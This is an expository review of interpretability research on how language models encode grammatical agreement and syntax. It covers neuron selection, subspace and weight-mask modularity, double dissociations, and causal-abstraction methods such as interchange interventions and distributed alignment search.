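Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for such neurons in today's larger transformers, searching seven open models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion weights. They borrowed a method from brain imaging, where researchers find the regions that respond to faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. They instead compared responses to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs covering 67 constructions.

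For each construction, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every neuron's activation at the last token. They ran a *t*-test on each neuron to compare the two kinds of sentence and kept the 1 percent with the highest scores. A neuron here is one entry of the hidden state at one layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 3,072 entries, or about 86,000 neurons, so the 1 percent kept for each construction is about 860.

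These sets are stable. When the researchers split a construction's sentence pairs into halves and searched each half separately, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 percent of their neurons, depending on the construction. Random sets would share 1 percent. Searching for a difference between two arbitrary groups of grammatical sentences gave an overlap of only 1.03 percent.

The sets of neurons are much less stable across constructions. No neuron in any model belonged to all 67 sets, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma-3-4B, belonged to 52. The main exception was agreement, which BLiMP divides into determiner–noun ("these keys"), subject–verb ("the keys are") and anaphor agreement ("the girl saw herself"). The table gives the average overlap, in percent, between the neurons for two constructions.

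| Category | Same category | Another kind of agreement | Other constructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject–verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models and that the models have no all-purpose syntax neurons. The second conclusion is more secure. To check whether the agreement neurons respond to any odd sentence, they replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning without breaking a grammatical rule. The neurons that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13.3 percent, close to the 15.3 percent overlap for anaphor agreement and other agreement, so some of what the three categories share may be a response to unexpected words.

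The paper also reports the same pattern in Russian and Chinese, but the figures for Chinese are weak. Gemma's neurons for agreement between nouns and classifiers (counting words placed between a numeral and a noun) overlapped by 0.5 percent with those for other kinds of agreement and by 2.1 percent with those for other constructions, the opposite of the English pattern. The researchers also compared 57 languages on subject–verb agreement alone and found that languages with similar grammar tend to share more neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

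Ablating the neurons that respond most strongly to a construction lowered accuracy on new sentences with that construction by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but only 0.8 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Most of these models, then, still process a construction fairly well without those neurons.

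These ablations measure whether removing the neurons for a construction harms that same construction, so they don't test separateness either. A double dissociation would also require that removing the neurons for agreement leave, say, questions intact, and that removing the neurons for questions leave agreement intact. The overlaps can't replace that test, because two constructions that share all their neurons could still depend on different directions, as number and tense do in the toy hidden state. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that looking at neurons one by one can miss such structure.

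### Looking for modules along other axes

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, propose a way to find such structure. They transform the hidden state *h* with an invertible matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and a residual for everything else:

*Q**h* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_res].

To ablate function A, they set *z*_A to zero and transform the result back with *Q*⁻¹. They use three families of matrices, each including the one before. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds if different neurons serve the two functions. A rotation can mix neurons but keeps all lengths and angles. A general invertible map can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

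A hidden state with two neurons shows what the last family adds. Let *n* stand for number and *t* for tense, each +1 or −1, and suppose that

*h* = *n*(1, 0) + *t*(1, 1).

Neuron 1 has the value *n* + *t* and neuron 2 the value *t*. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes number and leaves tense. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves *n* + *t*, which no longer determines number with certainty. Rotating the axes can't separate number from tense, because their directions are 45 degrees apart and rotated axes stay at right angles. A skewed map can separate them by using the new coordinates *h*₁ − *h*₂ = *n* and *h*₂ = *t*. Setting the first to zero and transforming back gives *t*(1, 1), and setting the second to zero gives *n*(1, 0), so each ablation removes exactly one property.

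The researchers score a division with a double-dissociation index. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation targets, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the drops on the task it should spare. Then

DDI = max(min(*d*₁, *d*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂), 0).

One experiment used recurrent networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a context signal indicated.

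| Part ablated | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The targeted drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unwanted ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The scale nominally runs to 1, but the index can't exceed about 0.37 here, because a network that guesses between two answers is still right half the time. Only the general map worked in these networks; permutations and rotations scored close to zero. The last row shows that both tasks also depend on the residual, so the two modules don't account for everything.

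The paper's main test case is a kind of network that neuroscientists had considered non-modular. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once and found clusters of specialised neurons when the nonlinear function was softplus but not when it was tanh. Saha and colleagues trained both kinds of network, with 256 neurons and 11 tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. By their measure, 74 percent of the softplus neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30 percent of the tanh neurons.

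| How the network is divided | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A trained permutation, which searches for a better assignment of neurons than the ranking gives, raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So the tanh network has almost no modules among its neurons but fairly clear ones among its directions. The 0.47 for the general map is the best result over all the settings the researchers tried, so it is probably somewhat too high. The search is also imperfect, because the last row of the softplus column is lower than the one above it, which should never happen when every rotation is also an invertible map.

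### Whether a trained map finds modules or makes them

Being separable by a general linear map, which lets a researcher redraw the axes freely, is a much weaker property than being stored in different neurons. If a hidden state is the sum of one vector for number and another for tense, and neither is a multiple of the other, there is always a skewed map that separates them. In a space with 256 dimensions, two unrelated properties will nearly always meet this condition.

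But the map alone can't produce the result, because the score comes from running the original network with part of its hidden state removed. The network's own weights determine which task it then performs worse on. If both tasks depend on the same computation, no choice of axes should make the removal harm only one of them.

In Saha and colleagues' tests on the motion and colour networks, trained maps averaged 0.261. Random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. These controls rule out the possibility that any sufficiently flexible map would score as well, but they are easy to pass, because a random map or one trained on meaningless labels has little chance of finding where the tasks are.

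A harder test uses pairs of real tasks that overlap. Comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing two stimuli separated by a delay require the same comparison, but the second task also requires memory. For this pair, the best index was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For a pair in which one task adds a context signal to the other's comparison, the best index was 0.048 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. Training used real information about both tasks but failed to separate them. In an image model, it also failed to separate the content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category, which the content determines.

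Together, the controls support the claim that the map finds a division that already exists in these recurrent networks. But "module" means less here than it did for the LSTM's number units. It means that a suitable change of coordinates lets someone damage one task and largely spare another, not that the network itself computes the two tasks in separate components. Finding the map also took thousands of labelled examples.

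### Syntax and meaning as subspaces

The same paper applies the method to language models. According to its abstract, syntax and semantics dissociate when subspaces are ablated. But in the language models, the researchers tested whether matching sentences are close together in each subspace, and didn't ablate anything.

They trained the map on 3,900 sentences, each with two partners. One was a paraphrase. The other, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the same grammatical template but different words. The training pulls a sentence towards its paraphrase in the semantic block and towards its grammatical partner in the syntactic block, and pushes it away from other sentences. For the test, the researchers used 627 new sentences and checked whether the nearest neighbour in each block was a partner of the right kind. The score for syntax is

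*S*₁ = (Syn_syn − Sem_syn) / Syn_syn,

where Syn_syn is how often the syntactic block retrieves a grammatical partner and Sem_syn is how often the semantic block does. If the rates were 80 and 5 percent, for example, *S*₁ would be 0.94. The score for semantics, *S*₂, is the same with the roles reversed.

| Model | Map | Syntax, *S*₁ | Semantics, *S*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Permutation | 0.17 | 0.04 |
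| | Rotation | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| | General | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| | General | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| | General | 0.95 | 0.79 |

(The main text attributes the middle set of scores to GPT-2 XL, but the appendix makes clear that they belong to Pythia-410M.)

The contrast between the permutations and the other maps is large in all three models, so sentences with the same structure and sentences with the same meaning cluster along different directions. It is less certain that the directions for structure represent syntax. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Snakes smell through tongues in their mouths when flickering" have the same template, but they also share the words "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that recorded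 only the function words and the endings could retrieve many of the right partners without representing how the words fit together. Saha and colleagues point out that such partners rarely have the same token at the same position, but this doesn't exclude the possibility, because the hidden states were averages over all the tokens in a sentence, and an average ignores position. They also concede that paraphrases often share many words, which makes the semantic task easier.

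The controls with shuffled labels and overlapping functions covered only recurrent networks and image models. For language models, the paper provides evidence that syntactic and semantic information can be decoded separately, but none yet that the model uses them separately. One could test this by removing the syntactic block while the model runs. If use is separate, the model should begin to choose "is" after "the keys to the cabinet" but still prefer "the keys opened the door" to "the keys drank the door". Removing the semantic block should have the reverse effect. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests of this kind as the natural next step.

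### Masks over the weights

Weights are parts of the network itself, whereas neurons and directions are parts of what it computes, so a module made of weights would be closer to what an engineer calls a component. In 2020 Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a way to look for such modules in a trained network. They froze its weights, gave each one a switch, and trained the switches so that the network performed one chosen function with as few weights as possible. The weights left on formed the subnetwork for that function. Removing this subnetwork shows what else depended on it.

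They asked both whether different functions use different weights and whether the same function uses the same weights wherever it occurs. Common networks often did not reuse weights this way. A network that had to do two additions, for instance, tended to learn addition twice. For grammar, this would mean one set of weights for agreement in main clauses and another for agreement in relative clauses. Each set could pass a double dissociation against some other function, but neither would be a module for agreement in general. The overlaps that Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured suggest that the neurons for subject–verb agreement are partly reused from one construction to the next.

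Michael Lepori and colleagues later used masks to isolate subnetworks for subject–verb agreement and other tasks. They reported that removing the subnetwork for one function often left the other function working. This tests separateness more directly than any of the work on single neurons in large models.

Masks can also create the structure they are meant to find. Suppose an output neuron receives number (*n*) through two connections with weights 1 and −1, and tense (*t*) through two more with the same weights. The contributions cancel, so the neuron always outputs *n* − *n* + *t* − *t* = 0. A mask that deletes the second, third and fourth connections leaves *n*, so the neuron now detects number perfectly, although the original network had no number detector. A mask for a real model has millions of switches and can learn a good deal by itself, as a powerful probe can, so testing the subnetwork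 alone is not enough to show that the full model computes the feature.

Removing the kept connection from the intact network would not show that the module is false either, because the output would change from 0 to −*n*, as if that connection had been the network's source of number. A better check is to run the same mask search on an untrained network. If it finds an equally good subnetwork there, the subnetwork's performance comes from the mask search rather than from the network's training.

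### Layers in five architectures

Layers are the largest parts that researchers treat as possible modules. In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) tested whether an architecture has a characteristic layer for the information it tracks. Jiang trained small four-layer transformers, LSTMs, gated recurrent units, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that updates a running state as recurrent networks do.

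The models were tested on three artificial tasks: reporting whether they had seen an odd or even number of 1s, tracking the order of three objects as they swapped places, and reporting how many brackets were open, up to ten. In the first two tasks, linear probes could read the answer only at the last layer of the recurrent and Mamba models, while in transformers it became readable gradually across layers. In the bracket task, probes could read the answer at the first layer of transformers and within about the first two layers of the other models. The layer where a probe succeeds therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture, and a result about one grammatical property may not carry over to another.

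Jiang first explained the difference by contrasting running totals with the tracking of nested structure. In a revised version, Jiang withdraws this explanation because the number of open brackets is itself a running total of opening minus closing brackets, and leaves the cause open. Jiang also reports in the revision that probes on the bracket task were perfect at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended partly on how the analysis broke ties.

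In three pretrained models fine-tuned on the bracket task, the most readable layer can be far from the most sensitive one. The drops are in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four training runs.

| Model | Layer where the probe is best | Layer where ablation costs most | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

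The drops vary greatly between runs, and each comes from removing a single direction, which left the answer readable. Jiang also removed directions from the small models until probes failed or 100 were gone. For the odd-or-even task, this meant removing between 66 and 100 of a layer's 128 directions on average, and it is hard to call a part that large a module. Each model had learned only one task, so the experiment couldn't show whether a second function would have survived the removal.

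Models with the same architecture, trained on the same task, can still arrange the computation differently. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two solutions that transformers learn for the task with three objects. In one, the model computes at around the second layer whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which narrows six possible orders to three, and computes the exact order later. The other solution has no such stage. A layer that looks like a module for a step in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another.

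### Double dissociations without modules

All these tests assume that a double dissociation is evidence of separate parts. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut challenged this assumption with a neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the connections that adjusted a rough meaning towards a familiar one impaired its reading of concrete words more. Neuropsychologists had seen both patterns in patients and could have inferred separate systems for the two kinds of word, but the network used both sets of connections for both kinds.

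For example, suppose two parts of a model both support number and tense, and the model gets a property right whenever the total support for it is above 0.5 and guesses when it is below.

| Part removed | Support for number | Support for tense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | both correct |
| Part 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | number lost, tense correct |
| Part 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | number correct, tense lost |

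Measured by accuracy, the double dissociation is perfect. The index of Saha and colleagues would be 0.5, the maximum when each property has two possible answers. But part 1 provides 60 percent of the support for number and 40 percent for tense, so neither part comes close to serving only one function.

A double dissociation still rules out the possibility that one function is just easier than the other, but inferring two modules from it requires more evidence. Researchers can measure the model's output probabilities as well as its accuracy, which in the example would show that each removal weakens both properties. They can also remove a part gradually to see whether the spared function starts to get worse.

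Plaut also found that individual lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects. A researcher who tries many ablations and reports the cleanest may therefore be reporting a chance result. This risk is lower for Lakretz and colleagues than for most, because they repeated their key findings in LSTMs trained from other random starting points, and the connections to the gates explain the effect of removing a number unit.

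## Whether an intervention singles out one explanation

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's hidden states from which a probe can decode grammatical number. Removing the direction leaves tense intact, and reversing it changes the model's preferred verb from "is" to "are". The direction could still represent the number of the subject, the number of the first noun, or the form of the verb the model is about to produce. In "The keys to the cabinet" all three are plural, so the intervention has the same result whichever one the direction represents. To choose between them, the researcher has to compare the network with a specific algorithm, step by step.

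### Swapping part of a hidden state

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for this comparison. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables with a part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matched part. The researcher changes the part with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on a base input but replacing the part's values with those it has for another input, the source. If the network's output agrees with the algorithm's for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

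Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. If the sum of the first two numbers comes from the source input (4, 5, 6) instead, the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and so should the network.

The toy hidden state *h* = *n*(1, 1) + *t*(1, −1), where *n* is number and *t* is tense, shows how this works for agreement. The base is "The key to the cabinet" in a present-tense story, so the next word is "is". The source is "The keys to the cabinet" in a past-tense story, so the next word is "were". The proposed algorithm works out number and tense separately and then picks the verb. With the number from the source and the tense from the base, it gives "are".

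To swap along a direction *a* of length 1, the researcher computes

*h*′ = *b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*) *a*,

where *b* and *s* are the hidden states for the base and the source, here (0, −2) and (0, 2).

| Part swapped | New hidden state | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1) | (2, 0) | are |
| Neuron 1 | (0, −2) | is |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 2) | were |
| Whole state | (0, 2) | were |

Only the swap along (1, 1) has the result that the algorithm predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. For the direction (1, 1), it is 100 percent over all 16 pairs of the four possible states. A swap that has no effect would still score 50 percent, because in half of those pairs the subjects have the same number and the verb shouldn't change. When Geiger and colleagues compared places in a network, they therefore counted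 only pairs for which the algorithm predicts a different output.

Swapping also avoids a problem with ablation. Arora points out in *The Hittite problem*, a blog post on interpretability methods, that nobody knows what a vector of zeros represents in a model, and it may not represent "no information".

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, in examples full of words like "every" and "no". One variable in their algorithm was the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences. Probes could decode this relation from nearly every place examined, with or without a correction for selectivity, but swaps worked in only a few. The match between the model and the algorithm also held only on subsets of the 1,000 examples tested. Good performance doesn't guarantee a match. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable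 Neural Networks* (2021), a BERT model trained with extra generated examples did excellently on the same task but had very low interchange-intervention accuracy.

### Training the direction to be swapped

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which direction to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds one by training. It keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts the direction *a* to maximize the probability of the source's verb after the swap. Unlike a probe, DAS learns from the model's own output.

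*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction, on 29 linguistic tasks and nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Both sentences in each minimal pair are grammatical but call for different next words. For instance, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". Each direction had 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs.

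They measured the effect of a swap by the change in the odds,

log [ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p′(are) / p′(is)) ],

where p is the probability before the swap and p′ the probability after it. If "is" was nine times as probable as "are" before, and "are" is nine times as probable as "is" afterwards, the effect is log 81, or about 4.4. For each layer they took the position in the sentence where the swap worked best, and then averaged over layers and tasks.

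Training a direction on the model's output might create an effect rather than reveal an existing one. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In the control version, the swap has to make the model output "dog" instead of one answer and "give" instead of the other. There is no reason to expect a language model to connect a plural subject with "give". Selectivity is again the difference between the two tasks, here the size of the effect on the original task minus its size on the control task.

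| Method | Effect, Pythia-410M | Selectivity, Pythia-410M | Effect, Pythia-6.9B | Selectivity, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of averages | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but in the bigger model it is less selective than an ordinary probe. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training. DAS even had an effect in an untrained Pythia-1B, which could not have learned grammar.

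The results support linear probes. A probe is trained without information about how the model uses a hidden state, yet swapping along its direction changed the odds by a factor of about 30 in the largest model. The two methods also largely located the information in the same places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because their training objectives differ. For example, the word "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". In Pythia-1B, the negation had its effect at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the later ones.

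### Maps that match any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable lies along a direction or in a subspace, but a network may encode it in another way. In the toy network whose two neurons have the same sign for plural subjects and opposite signs for singular ones, no single direction works for every pair of states. Swapping neuron 2 turns the singular state (1, −1) into the plural (1, 1) if the source is (1, 1), but changes nothing if the source is (−1, −1), which is also plural. A nonlinear map solves this by replacing the two values *x* and *y* with *x* and *xy*. Swapping the product and transforming the result back then transfers grammatical number correctly for every pair.

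The definition of causal abstraction allows nonlinear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, provided the maps are invertible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under five assumptions, that without further limits on these maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

| Assumption | How plausible it is for language models |
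|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True, because texts are finite strings of tokens |
| Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states | Holds with probability one for exact numbers, though rounding can break it |
| In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Likely for reasonable algorithms and large networks |
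| The network solves the task | Usually true of the networks people want to explain |

Each hidden state identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can rewrite the state as two parts, one with the value of the algorithm's variable and one that identifies the input. A swap that changes the variable creates a combination that no input produces. Nothing constrains where the inverse map sends this combination, so the inverse can send it to a hidden state that leads to the algorithm's answer. If the swap doesn't change the variable, the original state comes back and the network gives its usual output, so the network has to solve the task for that output to match the algorithm's.

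The proof doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map by training, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Their experiments are more worrying. In one task, the model reads text like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks which name is repeated and outputs the other. With a nonlinear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 percent in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because these models violate its last assumption.

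Nonlinear maps also erased differences between layers. In a small network that checked whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the first two layers but much worse in the third. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three. Only the linear results would have led a researcher to a conclusion about where the network stores the comparison.

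One algorithm matched poorly with every kind of map. It copied the first vector and computed the answer from that copy, and its score stayed near 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small for it. In practice, researchers can't yet match a network to any algorithm they like, but a good match with a powerful map is still weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

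### Directions that are normally inactive

A swap along a single direction can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using a network of three neurons. Let the input *x* be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The third neuron passes the input to the output. The first also varies with the subject's number, but it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

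The table shows what happens to a singular base when the source is plural.

| Part swapped | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 (singular) |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 (singular) |
| Neuron 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 (plural) |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | +1 (plural) |

The last swap works as well as swapping neuron 3. It picks up the difference in number from neuron 1 and writes part of it into neuron 2, which then changes the output. Neuron 2 never changes the output in normal operation, so the swap has opened a pathway that the network doesn't use.

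Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. Besides attention, each layer contains a feed-forward part, which in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the feed-forward part for the order of the two names, using the same kind of sentence as Sutter and colleagues later did. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, the main hidden state that every layer reads and adds to. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

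| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without what later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without what later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

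When Makelov and colleagues remove the component of the direction that later weights map to zero, most of the effect disappears in the feed-forward part, but nearly all of it remains in the residual stream. They call the feed-forward result an interpretability illusion and regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to neuron 3 of the toy network, which carries the signal by design. Removing the part of that neuron's direction that doesn't affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector keeps only 20 percent of the effect, so the test would reject neuron 3 even though it is the correct answer.

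This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. But the full effect also returns for the direction (1, 1, 0), so the test fails to separate the two in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here because rotating the hidden state exchanges the roles of the directions. They argue that this exchange is impossible within a single component of GPT-2.

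Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the feed-forward part switched at most 4.2 percent of predictions, in a model that does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time. They would count this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components may contribute to the same task, so three like this one could together change the prediction. Whether there is an illusion to explain therefore depends on the choice of measure. CausalGym also measures changes in odds and so would count a partial effect, though it swaps only in the residual stream, where the problem seems less likely.

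The first two rows for GPT-2 are the best evidence for the original worry. Replacing the whole feed-forward part with its real values from the other sentence did not promote the wrong name, while replacing one direction within it had a clear effect. Wu and colleagues would call this a fact about the geometry of the representation, and it may be, but it concerns states the model doesn't normally reach. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 handles ordinary sentences should check that swapping the whole component works before trusting a swap of one direction inside it.

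### Several explanations for one small network

Even exact tests with no trained map can leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and then combine the answers.

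Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms by matching their variables with groups of neurons. Both reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent, each in several different places in the network. The researchers also worked in the reverse order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest and then interpreting the neurons in them. Many of these parts made no errors, and the neurons in a given part had more than one consistent interpretation.

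These explanations conflict. Two descriptions of a network can both be true if one is more detailed than the other, but Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. They count two explanations as incompatible if the algorithms differ, or if the algorithm is the same but the neurons differ.

It isn't clear how far the result carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few swaps are available to tell the algorithms apart, whereas agreement can be tested on endless new sentences. But a large model also has far more places where a variable could seem to be. Méloux and colleagues don't insist on one correct explanation. A researcher could be satisfied with any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it, which is close to the standard of Sharkey and colleagues. For that purpose, two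 algorithms that always make the same predictions are equally good.

### An agreement mechanism shared by two languages

In 2024 Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà described a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, an open Google model, that covers both English and Spanish. According to Graichen and colleagues, one of the pair's tests pushed the activations of the mechanism's components for Spanish sentences in the direction of their activations for English ones. This switched the model's predicted Spanish verb from singular to plural, or vice versa.

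A probe trained on English that also worked in Spanish would show only that the model encodes grammatical number similarly in the two languages. The experiment by Ferrando and Costa-jussà also gives evidence about whether the model uses a shared code to choose a Spanish verb, and in which components. Its result also has fewer alternative explanations than a swap within one language. English and Spanish verbs are mostly different tokens, so an intervention that merely favoured particular English words would be unlikely to produce the right Spanish ones.

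The result doesn't establish what the shared signal represents. It could equally be "the verb will be plural" or "the subject is plural", since reversing either would change the number of the Spanish verb. The account identifies where the model handles agreement and shows that both languages use the same mechanism, which is more than any probe could do. Determining which rule the mechanism follows requires sentences for which the candidate rules predict different verb forms.

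### Ways of narrowing the choice

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think the model encodes a feature linearly. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. We would expect this if the linear map were tracking something real, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize this intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Simplicity is also not enough, since CausalGym's "dog" and "give" results and the GPT-2 direction each involved a swap along one direction. It helps more to choose the direction without using the model's outputs, as a linear probe does, and then test its effect.

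Testing on new data catches maps that have memorised their training examples. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so new sentences alone are not enough. For agreement, the test could use new nouns, new constructions or another language. New data won't expose every problem. In the three-neuron network, the swap along (1, 1, 0) gives the right output for every possible pair of inputs because it depends on the weights, not on particular examples.

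Researchers can also commit to predictions before running the experiment. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims. The method of Geiger and colleagues partly commits to a prediction in advance, because the researcher starts with a stated algorithm but then searches many places in the network for a match. A stricter procedure would fix both the algorithm and the direction using one set of sentences, then predict the results on other sentences before testing them.

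The three readings of the number direction show how this could work. The table lists the next word each reading predicts after a swap along that direction at the last word shown.

| Base and source | Subject's number | First noun's number | Form of the next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The key to the cabinet", "The keys to the cabinet" | are | are | are |
| "Near the cabinet the key", "Near the cabinets the key" | is | are | is |
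| "The key fell, so I picked", "The keys fell, so I picked" | them | them | it |

The first row is the usual agreement test, where every reading predicts "are". The readings differ in the other two rows. Suppose the model answers "is" and then "it". Someone who believed that the direction holds the subject's number could reply that the model uses this record only for verbs and has another for pronouns. That may well be true, but it is a new hypothesis and needs a new test. Without a written prediction, it would be easy to mistake the new hypothesis for the original one.
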